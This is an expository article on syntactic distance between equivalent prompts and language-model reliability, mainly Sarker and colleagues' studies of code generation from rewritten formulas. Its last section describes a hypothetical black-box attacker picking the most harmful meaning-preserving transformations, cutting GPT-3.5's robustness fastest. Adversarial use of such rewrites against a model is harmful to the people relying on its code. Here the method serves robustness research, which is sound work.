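# Syntactic distance between prompts and the reliability of language models

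## Prompts that differ in form but ask for the same thing

A large language model produces text in reply to a user's prompt, and the user can nearly always write the same request in several ways. Researchers who study syntactic distance count the rewriting steps that separate two such prompts and ask whether a model's answers become less reliable as the count grows.

In *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, for a C program that finds every b-digit number that is also the b-th power of a natural number. For b = 2, these are the two-digit squares: 16, 25, 36, 49, 64 and 81. When the prompt stated the condition as x = a^b (a to the power b), GPT-4o wrote code that set x to a^b. Sarker and colleagues then changed the condition to x + b = a^b + b and left the English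 text of the prompt alone. Adding b to both sides doesn't change which values of x satisfy the condition, but GPT-4o now wrote code that set x to a^b + b, as though x stood alone on the left of the equation. With a = 4 and b = 2, this code sets x to 18 instead of 16.

A language model generates its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by computing a probability for every possible next token and selecting one. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually comes next receives a higher probability. The form x = a^b presumably occurs in that text far more often than x + b = a^b + b, which few people have a reason to write.

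Researchers measure how well a model answers questions by using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has four-option questions on 57 subjects, including law and computer science. Accuracy is usually the share of questions the model answers correctly, and random guessing among four options would give about 25%. Most benchmarks word each question only one way, so accuracy measures how well the model does on that wording.

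### Syntax and meaning

An expression's syntax is the symbols or words it contains and their order. *Reliability of Checking an Answer Given by a Mathematical Expression* (2016) defines two mathematical expressions as syntactically equal if they have exactly the same representation, and semantically equal if they represent the same mathematical object. In practice, it is enough to treat two prompts as semantically equivalent when a correct answer to one is a correct answer to the other.

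How firmly anyone can establish that two prompts are equivalent depends on the material. The natural way to compare two formulas is to subtract one from the other and check whether the result is always zero. A general procedure can do this for polynomials, which use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, but not for all formulas. *Undecidable problems* (2012), a survey of questions that no algorithm can settle, gives the example of homework-grading software that has to decide whether two expressions define the same function. No program can do this correctly for every pair if the expressions can include sine and absolute value. Ordinary software can fail on much simpler formulas. *Reliability of Checking an Answer* reports a computer algebra system that could not determine that 2^x equals e^(x·log 2).

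Sarker and colleagues avoid the difficulty of comparing two arbitrary formulas by starting with one formula and applying only rules that preserve its meaning, such as adding the same number to both sides or multiplying both sides by a nonzero number. Every variant is therefore equivalent to the original, however strange it looks.

The model's programs need a different check, since two programs can look nothing alike and still do the same job. Sarker and colleagues wrote a correct reference program for each prompt, ran it and the model's program on 100 random inputs, and compared the outputs. Two programs that match on all 100 inputs could still differ on one that wasn't tested. This risk seems modest here, because the team read through 100 generated programs by hand and found none that the tests had wrongly passed. In the example of the powers, b can only range from 1 to 19, so 19 tests would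 cover every case.

Ordinary sentences allow neither proof nor test, and somebody has to judge. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had one language model rewrite benchmark questions, then filtered the results with two automatic checks of meaning. Human annotators looked at about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and judged whether both questions "ask the exact same thing", with 92–98% agreement across the datasets. That is good, but the remainder matters when effects are small. On one set of school mathematics problems, some of the models in the same study changed their verdict on only about 3 questions in 100, and a few faulty rewrites per hundred could account for part of that. (A stricter check with several judges left the study's conclusions unchanged.)

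Judges also use different criteria for whether two prompts ask for the same thing. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), a study of automatic paraphrasing, annotators could disagree on whether a sentence sounded natural and whether it kept its meaning, particularly when a synonym had replaced a word. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser criterion tied to the task: a change preserves meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. By that standard, 99.8% of the cases checked passed, including questions full of typing errors. Fewer might pass if the two texts had to say precisely the same thing. Results on reworded sentences are therefore always open to doubt about whether the meaning changed, unlike results on formulas.

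### Accuracy, consistency and robustness

Suppose three models each receive four equivalent prompts, to which the correct answer is 3. The answers below are invented.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve 2x = 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Solve 2x + 1 = 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Solve x + x = 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Solve 6 = 2x | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, which is 100% for Model A, 0% for Model B and 75% for Model C. Consistency is whether a model gives the same answer to two variants, right or wrong. Models A and B are perfectly consistent, while Model C gives matching answers on three of the six possible pairs of prompts. Robustness is whether performance holds up when prompts are reworded. A benchmark with only the wording "Solve 2x = 6" would give Models A and C the same perfect score, even though Model C fails on another wording.

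Model B shows why a measure of robustness must take correctness into account. Its accuracy does not drop when the wording changes, but only because it is already as low as it can be. Sarker and colleagues ran into the same problem with their first definition, under which a code generator is robust if it produces equivalent programs for equivalent prompts. A generator that answered every prompt with a program that prints 0 would count as robust. The measure they use instead, the syntactic robustness degree, is the share of prompt variants for which the generated program behaves like the correct reference program.

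Real models come close to Model B. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on multiple-choice questions in the original wording and in five paraphrases. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. Four of the weakest models had the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, always between 22% and 27%. We would expect this if all four gave the same option number for every question.

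Consistent errors can still be useful evidence. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) compares a model's answers to the same questions in different languages and points out that the model could have learned a correct answer separately in each language. The same wrong answer in two languages is harder to explain this way, because the training text would have to contain the same mistake in both. Matching wrong answers are therefore a better sign than matching correct ones that both answers come from one internal representation.

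The opposite case, in which accuracy holds steady while individual answers change, is also common. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen-3 0.6B, a very small model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared the grade for each problem's original wording with the grade that most wordings of that problem received. Accuracy fell only from 62.7% to 60.3%, but the grade changed on 17.7% of the problems. These figures imply that about 10% of the problems went from right to wrong and nearly 8% went from wrong to right, so the changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

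For this reason Faghih and colleagues also report a stricter score, the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording, and a looser one, the share it answers correctly in at least one wording. In the invented table, Model C fails the question by the strict score and passes it by the loose one. A user who will phrase a question only once, in an unpredictable way, has more reason to care about the strict score.

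### Different answers to an unchanged prompt

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different pick early on can change the rest of the reply. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which should make every run identical.

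In practice, a model often gives different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) describes an experiment in which one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. All the replies were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The replies differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can alter the last digits of a sum. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a change in the last digits can change which token the model picks. After the engineers kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 replies matched.

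Variation between runs can look exactly like sensitivity to wording. If a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on any run of either the original prompt or a variant, an experimenter who runs each prompt once will get one right answer and one wrong answer in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the rewording had no effect.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the benchmark. Averaging over many runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Sarker and colleagues used the most deterministic settings they could find and ran each prompt five times, which helps with prediction noise, but their 52 starting prompts are still a small sample of the formulas people might write. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt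 once, and acknowledge that their figure for the effect of wording is therefore an upper bound.

Even a change that exceeds this noise may have a different cause from the one the experimenter had in mind. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference between the two rates is too small to distinguish from chance, so the first rate could be mistaken for evidence of bias if reported alone. Similarly, in a study of syntactic distance, an error rate after three rewriting steps means little without the error rate after one step and repeated runs of the original prompt.

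### Distance from the original and distance from the training text

Two questions about rewritten prompts are easy to confuse: whether reliability falls as the number of rewriting steps from the original rises, and whether it falls as a prompt becomes less like the training text.

The number of steps needed to reach a form depends on where the rewriting starts, but the form's familiarity, meaning its likeness to the training text, does not. For example, adding b to both sides turns x = a^b into x + b = a^b + b, and subtracting b turns it back. Each change takes one step, but the first ends in a rare form and the second in a common one. If only the number of steps mattered, simplifying a formula would reduce a model's reliability as much as complicating it.

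A model's familiarity with a test's wording can also vary while the test stays the same. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one model on English documents and another on the same kind of documents after machine translation into Spanish and back, which kept the content but changed the wording. Both models then took the same English multiple-choice tests, and their scores differed under the standard scoring method. The gap narrowed when each answer option was given several phrasings and scored by the phrasing to which the model assigned the highest probability. This shows that a score can depend on how well a test's wording matches a model's training text. Because the experiment rephrased only the answers, it does not show how rewriting the prompt would affect scores.

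In most experiments, the further a prompt is from the original wording, the further it also is from text familiar to the model. Published benchmarks are on the internet, where developers collect training text, so a model's training data may include the original wording. Lunardi and colleagues suspect this because they found that more models did better on the original wording in older benchmarks than in newer ones, though with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant.

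A prompt's length and the algebra it requires can change along with the number of steps. The condition x + b = a^b + b is longer than x = a^b, and it requires cancelling b to find x. Unfamiliar form, length and the extra algebra could each explain GPT-4o's mistake equally well. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to vary one factor and hold the others fixed, for instance by comparing variants that are the same number of steps from the original but differ in length.

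## Theory: distance as a count of transformations

Sarker, Downing and colleagues defined syntactic distance in *Syntactic Robustness for LLM-based Code Generation* (2024) to test whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write equally good programs for equivalent equations. The team's 2026 paper, which includes the example of the two-digit squares, builds on this one.

Each prompt in the 2024 study has two parts, an English text T and a formula F. The text is a request for a C program that reads the coefficients of an equation and prints the values of x that satisfy it. The team rewrote only the formula, starting from seven equations: one linear, one quadratic, three trigonometric and two logarithmic.

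### The definitions

Two formulas are semantically equivalent if they are true for exactly the same values. The paper's example is the pair a×x + b = 0 and a×x + a + b = a. With a = 2 and b = 4, both are true only when x = −2. GPT-4 solved the shorter formula correctly, as x = −b/a, but its program for the longer one computed (a − b)/a, which gives −1 for the same values.

A transformation turns a formula into a semantically equivalent one. Sarker and colleagues made their variants using only transformations that never shorten a formula, which they call mutations. A formula's length is the number of symbols in it, so a×x + b = 0 has length seven and a×x + a + b = a has length nine. There are five rules: swap the two sides of the equation, or add, subtract, multiply by or divide by the same coefficient on both sides. The coefficient must already appear in the equation.

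In these definitions, a program is a function from inputs to outputs that always finishes and always gives the same output for the same input. Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, however differently they work inside. Two 32-bit inputs allow 2^64 combinations, about 18 quintillion, so the team tested 1,000 random ones in the 2024 study.

The team wrote the reference code for each equation by hand, though the definition also allows a machine-written program that somebody has validated.

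A code generator is syntactically robust if it produces equivalent programs for any two prompts that have the same English text and equivalent formulas. A generator whose programs always print 0 passes this test, even though the reference program for the two formulas above prints −2 when a = 2 and b = 4. The definition also doesn't allow for degrees of robustness, so a generator that fails on one variant in a thousand is no more robust than one that fails on all of them.

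The syntactic robustness degree solves both problems because it compares each program with the reference code and gives the share of variants that lead to a correct program. If 13 of 20 variants do, the degree is 65%.

A low degree doesn't always mean that rewriting caused the failures, because a model that cannot solve the original equation will probably fail on the variants too. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) instead compared the program a model wrote for each variant with the one it wrote for the original. This comparison isolates the effect of the rewording, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would look robust.

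A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Sarker and colleagues calculated the degree over five programs for each of their 627 variants, or 3,135 programs in all.

A variant F' has syntactic distance n from the original F when F' = M^n(F), where M^n stands for n mutations in a row, which may all be different.

### How the rule set determines the distance

The distance between a×x + b = 0 and a×x + a + b = a depends on which operations count as transformations. Adding a to the end of each side of the first formula gives a×x + b + a = 0 + a. We then have to reorder the sum on the left and delete the zero on the right to get the second formula. If the rule set treats reordering and deleting as separate transformations, the distance is three rather than one.

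Sarker and colleagues implemented their rules with SymPy, a Python library for algebra that normally reorders sums and drops zeros automatically, so the distance under their rules is one. Another of their examples shows the same simplification. Subtracting c from both sides of a×x² + b×x + c = 0 should leave c − c on the left, but the paper gives the variant as a×x² + b×x = −c.

Adding a rule to a rule set can shorten distances but never lengthen them, because every old sequence of steps is still allowed. For example, adding a and then b to both sides takes two steps if the rule handles one coefficient at a time, but one step if it also accepts a + b. Splitting a rule into smaller ones lengthens distances, as the tidying example shows. A distance of three therefore means little unless we know the rule set. We also can't compare three steps of algebra with three changes to the wording of an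 exam question, because they have no common unit.

### Shortest distance and applied count

The equation F' = M^n(F) leaves it unclear whether n is the number of transformations applied or the smallest number needed. If we swap the terms of a + b to get b + a and then swap them back, we have applied two transformations, but the shortest distance is zero because we are back at the original formula. Read literally, the equation would give a formula a distance of two from itself. Sarker and colleagues explain n as the number of mutations *needed* to reach the variant, which suggests that they mean the shortest distance.

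The 2024 study used only sequences in which no mutations cancelled each other out. Ensuring this is harder than it sounds, because the steps that cancel may not be next to each other. If we swap the sides of a×x + b = 0, add a to both sides and swap the sides again, no step undoes the one before it, yet the result is only one addition away from the original. If shorter distances are easier, counting such variants as distance three would make a model look more reliable at that distance than it is.

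The 2026 paper generates variants level by level, which guarantees that each variant's level is its shortest distance from the original formula. The original is level 0. The program applies every rule to it in every possible way, and the resulting formulas form level 1. It then applies every rule to every formula in level 1, discards any result that has already appeared, and puts the rest in level 2. It repeats this for as many levels as the experiment needs. A formula n steps from the original must be one step from some formula n − 1 steps away, so it first appears in level n.

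The guarantee depends on keeping every level complete. If the program kept only 20 formulas from level 1 to save time, it could miss a two-step route through a discarded formula and place a level 2 formula in level 3.

The number of possible variants grows quickly with distance. The equation a×x + b = 0 can be changed in nine ways in one step, by swapping its sides or by applying one of four operations with either a or b. The quadratic equation has a third coefficient, which adds four more ways, for a total of thirteen. Six equations with nine variants each and one with thirteen give 67 variants at distance 1. Sarker and colleagues also generated 20 variants of each equation at each distance from 2 to 5. These 560 variants and the 67 at distance 1 add up to their total of 627.

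With nine choices at each step, there are 9^5 = 59,049 sequences of five steps, but many of them lead to the same formula. If the rules allowed only adding or subtracting a or b, the order of the steps would not matter and just 20 different formulas would be five steps away. Multiplication makes the order matter. For example, adding a and then multiplying by b gives (a×x + b + a)×b = a×b, whereas multiplying first gives (a×x + b)×b + a = a. The 20 variants that the team tested at distance 5 are therefore probably a small share of those that exist.

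Growth is even faster in ordinary language, which has more substitutes to choose from. Paul and colleagues replaced up to five words in each description of a programming task, with five possible substitutes for each word. These settings allow about 1.67 million rewritten versions of their shortest description, which has 11 words. They report between 28 and 1,770 versions per task, about 236 on average, so they evidently generated only a small part of the full set.

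### Is it a true distance?

We can picture every formula as a point, with a line between two points whenever a single transformation turns one formula into the other. The syntactic distance between two formulas is the number of lines on the shortest route between their points.

In mathematics, a metric is a measure of distance that behaves like distance on a map. The distance from a point to itself is zero, and the distance between two different points is greater than zero. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. Going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly, a property called the triangle inequality.

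Pandey (2026), in *Metric preservation under approximate algebraic laws*, studies a distance of this kind between algebraic expressions, in which each step has a weight and the distance is the lowest total weight of any route. (If there is always a route with a lower total, the distance is the limit these totals approach.) The proof that it behaves like a distance is short. An expression can reach itself by a route with no steps, which has zero weight. Reversing a route doesn't change its total weight. And a route from A to B followed by a route from B to C is a route from A to C, so the distance from A to C can't be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

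Different expressions can have a distance of zero in Pandey's construction, because some steps may add nothing to the distance. If every step adds one, as in a simple count, only identical expressions have a distance of zero.

The argument about walking backwards works because every step in Pandey's construction can be undone in a single step, which may not be true of the rules in an experiment. For example, a rule that moves the first term of a sum to the end turns a + b + c into b + c + a in one step, but getting back takes two, by way of c + a + b, so the distance depends on the direction.

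Sarker and colleagues' own definition is more asymmetric. Adding a to both sides turns a×x + b = 0 into a×x + a + b = a. Subtracting a would reverse the change, but a mutation never shortens a formula. The longer formula is thus one mutation from the shorter one, while no number of mutations turns the longer one back into the shorter one. This doesn't matter if an experiment always starts from the simple formula and measures distance from there. It would matter when comparing two variants with each other, or when starting from a complicated formula and simplifying it. Including an inverse for every rule restores the symmetry.

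A bigger problem for an experiment on reliability is that a count gives every step the same weight. A rule set for program code could include both renaming a variable and replacing a loop with a function that calls itself, and each would count as one step. Even within one sequence, steps can have very unequal effects. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers changed programming prompts step by step and measured how far the models' written explanations moved from their explanation for the unchanged prompt, on a scale where 0 means identical wording and anything above about 0.30 reads as noticeably different. The first step, hiding the function's name, moved the median from 0 to about 0.24. The later steps replaced ordinary words with jargon, and by step 10 a quarter of the explanations had reached about 0.35. The scale measures only the explanations,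 and more than half of those that had moved by 0.30 or more came with programs that still passed the original tests.

One remedy is to give steps different weights, as Pandey does. Pandey's construction can also give less weight to a step deep inside a larger expression. But someone has to choose the weights, and if an experimenter bases them on how many errors each rule causes, errors will rise with distance partly because of how the weights were chosen. The weights would have to come from another source, such as human ratings of how different two formulas look, or a separate set of prompts.

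### When a transformation changes the meaning

The approach assumes that every step preserves meaning, but some familiar steps do so only under certain conditions. For example, if a = 2 and b = 0, then a×x + b = 0 has the single solution x = 0, but multiplying both sides by b gives 0 = 0, which is true for every x. Sarker and colleagues prevented this in their 2024 study by telling the model in every prompt to assume that no coefficient is 0. The multiplication rule in their 2026 paper excludes only the number 0 and allows any coefficient symbol, so multiplying by a symbol is valid only if the symbol can't be 0.

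Other rules also have conditions. Squaring both sides of x = 2 gives x² = 4, which is also true for x = −2. Renaming a variable in a program is safe only if nothing else in the same part of the program already has the new name, because otherwise two variables become one.

A mathematically valid step can fail on a computer because machines store numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose somebody rewrites a program's check that x = y as x×c = y×c, where c is not zero. In C, unsigned 32-bit integers wrap around to 0 at 2^32. If x is 0 and both y and c are 65,536, then y×c is exactly 2^32, which the computer stores as 0. Since x×c is also 0, the rewritten check passes even though x and y are different.

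Rounding caused Sarker and colleagues subtler trouble. The equation a×log(x) = b has the solution x = 10^(b/a). For the variant b/a² = log(x)/a, a model wrote a program that calculates the exponent as b/(a×a)×a. This is mathematically equal to b/a, but the program failed the test with a = 27 and b = 427, where the correct x is about 6.5 quadrillion. Numbers of that size in the usual 64-bit format are 1 apart, so any difference between two results is at least 50 times the team's tolerance of 0.02. The team handled such cases by reading the programs that matched the reference code on at least 90% of inputs.

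More steps usually mean more arithmetic in the formula, which gives a program that copies it more chances to round. Without checks that account for this, rounding could cause some of the apparent loss of reliability at larger distances, even if the model understood every formula.

### Other ways to measure how much a text has changed

Most other measures of textual difference need only the two texts, not a list of permitted transformations. This makes them convenient for comparing texts that other people have written, because finding the shortest chain of transformations between two given texts can be very hard, and for some sets of rules no algorithm can decide whether a chain exists.

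Edit distance, the most common alternative, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of characters or words that turns one text into the other. A program in which the variable `total` occurs ten times can illustrate how this differs from a count of transformations. Renaming the variable `t` throughout doesn't change what the program does, but changing a single `<` to `<=` makes a loop run once too often.

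| Measure | Renaming `total` to `t` in ten places | Changing one `<` to `<=` |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic distance | 1 | none (no permitted step connects them) |
| Edit distance in characters | 40 | 1 |
| Edit distance in words and symbols | 10 | 1 |
| Parse-tree distance, ignoring names and symbols | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding distance | depends on the embedding model | depends on the embedding model |

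The harmless change has a much larger edit distance than the harmful one. Edit distance doesn't account for meaning, whereas syntactic distance is defined only between texts with the same meaning.

The two measures are related when each step changes a limited number of characters. Writing "+ a" on both sides of an equation inserts four characters (leaving out spaces), so five such steps can't produce an edit distance of more than 20. This follows from the triangle inequality, and Pandey proves a general version of the bound. Renaming a variable or swapping the sides of an equation has no such limit, because the number of edits grows with the length of the text.

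A parse tree is a diagram of a sentence's grammar, in which each word hangs from the word it depends on. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, use the term "syntactic distance" for the smallest number of words that one must add to or delete from one tree to turn it into the other. A program called Stanza draws the trees. Only the structure counts, so swapping one noun for another usually makes no difference. In a restaurant review, replacing "atmosphere" with "aura" and "food" with "nutrient" gave a distance of 0. Replacing "and" and a comma with full stops gave 0.684. (The scores seem to be divided by the length of the sentence, since 0.684 is 13/19 and the sentence has 19 words and punctuation marks.)

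La Malfa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's internal representation of a sentence's grammar persists when the words change but the grammar doesn't. They therefore looked for rewrites that changed as many words and as little of the syntax tree as possible. The rewrites didn't have to preserve meaning, and often they didn't. For example, "A windpipe cell already knows it's a windpipe cell" became "A trachea cubicle already knows it's a windpipe cubicle", with a distance of 0 between the trees. Sarker and colleagues' distance isn't defined for this pair, because the two sentences don't mean the same thing.

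A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the embedding distance between two texts is the difference between their lists. Developers train the network to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A perfect embedding of meaning would put every semantically equivalent variant at distance zero from the original, whether it was one transformation away or fifty. In practice, embeddings also depend on wording, so the distance mixes changes of form with changes of meaning. An experimenter who finds more errors at larger embedding distances can't tell which kind of change caused them.

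Paul and colleagues compared ten measures, including character and word edit distance, overlap between phrases, and embedding distance. They began by counting replaced words but decided that this count was not enough to judge how similar two descriptions were. For example, changing two words in a request to replace a specified character with another character could produce a sensible sentence about an "applicable character" or a strange one about a "specified protagonist". The team therefore sorted the rewritten descriptions by each of the ten measures and recorded the distance at which a model first failed.

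The choice of measure affected the conclusions about the four tested models. When a neural network trained to judge similarity of meaning scored the distance, Gemini Pro was significantly more robust than each of the other three. Edit distance in words showed no significant difference between any of the models, perhaps because most first failures came after one or two replaced words, which left little room for the models to differ. Whether a model fails "close to" the original prompt therefore always depends on how distance is measured.

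The term "syntactic distance" has other meanings outside research on prompts. Linguists use it for how much the grammars of two languages differ. In work on parsing, it can mean the number of links between two words in a parse tree. *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* (2024) uses it for approximately equal expressions, where it means the smallest upper bound on their difference provable from a set of rules. There, too, the distance from A to B is guaranteed to equal the distance from B to A only if the rules include one for symmetry.

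### Two predictions for how reliability falls

Suppose a model writes a correct program for 90% of the original formulas. We call this starting value R0 and write R(n) for the syntactic robustness degree at distance n. If reliability falls as distance grows, we want to know the shape of the curve.

The simplest possibility is a constant loss, in which each step lowers reliability by the same number of percentage points, c. Reliability after n steps is then R(n) = R0 − c×n.

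The alternative is that failures are independent. Each step has the same chance, h, of ruining an answer that would otherwise have been correct, regardless of the steps before it. A share of 1 − h of the correct answers remains after one step and (1 − h)² after two, so R(n) = R0(1 − h)^n. With h = 5%, the first step removes 5% of 90, or 4.5 points. Later steps remove fewer points because fewer correct answers remain. The table compares this curve with a constant loss of 4.5 points per step.

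| Distance | Constant loss | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 81% | 81.2% |
| 5 | 67.5% | 69.6% |
| 10 | 45% | 53.9% |
| 20 | 0% | 32.3% |

Up to distance 5, the curves are almost the same. Telling 69.6% from 67.5% at distance 5 would take about 1,800 variants for the gap to be twice the standard error (the typical chance error in a measured percentage). Sarker and colleagues had 140 variants at that distance in 2024, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. Running each variant five times reduces only the prediction noise. At distance 10, about 125 variants would be enough, so testing variants further from the original is much more efficient than testing more variants close to it. These figures assume that we know R0, c and h exactly, so a real experiment would need more data.

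With enough data, we can tell the two cases apart. Under a constant loss, the difference between R(n) and R(n + 1) is the same at every distance, whereas if failures are independent, the ratio of R(n + 1) to R(n) is the same, at 0.95 in this example. A sharp drop at distance 1 followed by a level line would fit neither curve. It would suggest that reliability depends on whether the prompt keeps its original wording, perhaps because that wording was in the training data, and not on the number of steps.

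However, an average can hide how accuracy changes for individual formulas. If rewriting has no effect on half of the formulas and the other half lose 10% of their remaining correct answers at each step, the average starts at 90% and falls to 85.5% after one step, exactly as in the table, but it is still about 61% at distance 10 and 50% at distance 20. No single formula follows this curve. Experimenters would notice this only if they reported results for each original formula separately.

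The mix of rules also changes with distance. For a×x + b = 0, one of the nine variants at distance 1 is made by swapping the sides. No variant at distance 5 is made only by swaps, because two swaps in a row cancel. If swapping sides is easier for a model than dividing by a coefficient, the change in rules alone will make reliability fall between distances 1 and 5. An experimenter can avoid this by comparing variants made with the same rule at every distance, such as addition.

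Both curves also assume that reliability never rises as steps accumulate. But the model receives only the final formula, so a later step may produce a form that it handles well. The most direct way to check is to follow a single chain of rewrites, test the model after every step, and count how often it goes from a wrong program back to a correct one. GPT-4's results hint that this happens, since it did best on the quadratic equation at distance 3.

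## Controlled experiments on code generated from rewritten formulas

Sarker and colleagues (2026) test directly whether language models write worse programs as more transformations separate the variant from the original formula. Their 2024 study was a smaller first version, with seven equations, five transformation rules and two models.

### The prompts and the tests

The 2026 study uses 52 prompts, each containing a formula and asking for a C program. Sarker and colleagues divide them into reasoning prompts, where the model has to do some mathematics on the formula before writing the program, and translation prompts, where it only has to write the given formula in C.

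| Group | What the program must do | Reasoning | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve | Find the value that satisfies an equation | 7 | 0 |
| Evaluate | Calculate the value of an expression | 0 | 7 |
| Differential | Work with a formula that involves derivatives | 6 | 0 |
| MaTT | Answer a question from a benchmark of pure and applied mathematics | 2 | 4 |
| MATH | Answer a competition problem | 6 | 1 |
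| Clover | Meet a formal specification | 15 | 4 |

For example, in one pair of prompts, two bodies with masses a and b attract each other with a force of 9.8×a×b/d², where d is the distance between them. (9.8 is not the gravitational constant, but the program only has to follow the formula.) In the translation prompt, the task is to compute the force, so the model can copy the formula into its program. In the reasoning prompt, the task is to compute the work needed to move one body from distance c to distance e, so the model has to integrate the formula, which gives 9.8×a×b×(1/c − 1/e).

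The team defined 18 types of transformation for equations and 12 for expressions. An expression has no second side to balance, so a rule that adds a number must also subtract it, turning E into E + 3 − 3. Other types reorder a sum or product, add zero, multiply by one or rename a variable.

For each prompt, the team generated up to 20 variants at every distance from 1 to 5, about 4,000 in total. Each model answered every prompt five times. A program counted as correct if it compiled and matched the reference program on 100 random inputs. For 31 of the prompts, the team allowed small rounding differences between the two outputs.

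The main assessment used the 33 prompts outside the Clover group, of which 21 are reasoning prompts and 12 are translation prompts. It covered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and CodeLlama. The team also ran each GPT model with two prompting methods, making eight combinations of model and prompting method in all. Chain-of-thought prompting adds a phrase such as "Let's solve this step-by-step", while Deeply Understanding Problems (DUP) is meant to stop models from misreading mathematical questions.

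### Robustness at each distance

In all eight combinations, robustness fell as distance grew. GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting had the highest average robustness, at 87.4%, followed by GPT-4o without it, at 83.87%. GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting also declined most slowly, losing an average of 3.45 percentage points per step, while GPT-3.5 lost 9.52. Over five steps, these losses add up to about 17 and 48 points, respectively.

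We can't tell from an average loss per step when the loss occurred. GPT-3.5 would have the same average if it had lost all 48 points at the first step.

The 2024 results make this unlikely, at least for equations. The table shows the robustness Sarker and colleagues measured at each distance, averaged over their seven equations.

| Distance | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.05% | 70.40% |
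| 2 | 63% | 51% |
| 3 | 54% | 33% |
| 4 | 51.37% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 15.59% |

Both models kept getting worse well after the first step, but we can't tell from the figures whether each step costs a constant number of points or a constant share of the remaining correct answers. For GPT-4, a straight line that falls 11 points per step comes within 6 points of all five figures, and so does a curve that falls by 17.5% of its current value per step. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither fit is clearly better.

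### Reasoning and translation prompts

Across the eight combinations, robustness averaged 42.86% on reasoning prompts and 83.80% on translation prompts. Rewriting the formulas lowered robustness by about 30% on reasoning prompts and about 8% on translation prompts.

Much of the 41-point gap between the two averages for rewritten prompts existed before anyone rewrote a formula, because reasoning prompts are harder than translation prompts. If the falls of 30% and 8% are in percentage points, the models scored about 73% on the original reasoning prompts and 92% on the original translation prompts, a gap of 19 points. If the falls are proportions of the original scores, the models started at about 61% and 91%, a gap of 30 points.

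The difference between the two falls is more informative because it suggests why rewriting hurts. In a translation prompt, the model can usually copy the rewritten formula unchanged. A program containing 9.8×a×b/d² + 3 − 3 still prints the right force. In a reasoning prompt, the model has to deal with the extra terms. GPT-4o made its mistake with the two-digit squares by copying a formula it should have solved first.

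Performance fell much less on translation prompts than on reasoning prompts, which suggests that a large part of the drop on reasoning prompts comes from the additional algebra. If the formula's strange appearance alone caused the drop, we would expect performance to fall about as much on both. The comparison isn't clean, because most reasoning and translation prompts use different formulas. A cleaner test would use many pairs like the one about the two bodies, in which both prompts contain the same formula and the same rewrites.

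### Choosing which transformations to apply

Sarker and colleagues also asked how much damage an attacker could do by choosing the transformations deliberately. Their hypothetical attacker can see a model's answers but not its internal workings, and may change a formula only in ways that preserve its meaning.

The team first measured how much each type of transformation, used on its own, lowered GPT-3.5's robustness. They then used GPT-3.5 and the reasoning prompts to compare four ways of choosing the steps.

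| How the steps were chosen | Average robustness, distances 1 to 5 | Steps needed to bring robustness down to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| At random, and steps may cancel | 36.13% | 4 |
| At random, with the shortest distance guaranteed | 30.17% | 3 |
| Harmful types chosen more often | 17.54% | 2 |
| Only the most harmful half of the types | 14.64% | 2 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the team used the applied count or the syntactic distance. With the applied count, GPT-3.5 looked about 6 points more robust on average.

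The other two methods also guarantee the shortest distance, so we can compare them directly with the second row. At the same distances, using only the most harmful half of the types cut average robustness from 30.17% to 14.64%. Two well-chosen steps reduced robustness as much as three random ones. Bringing robustness down to 10% took three steps when using only the most harmful half, and five when choosing harmful types more often. We therefore can't predict a model's reliability from the number of steps unless we also know which steps they were.

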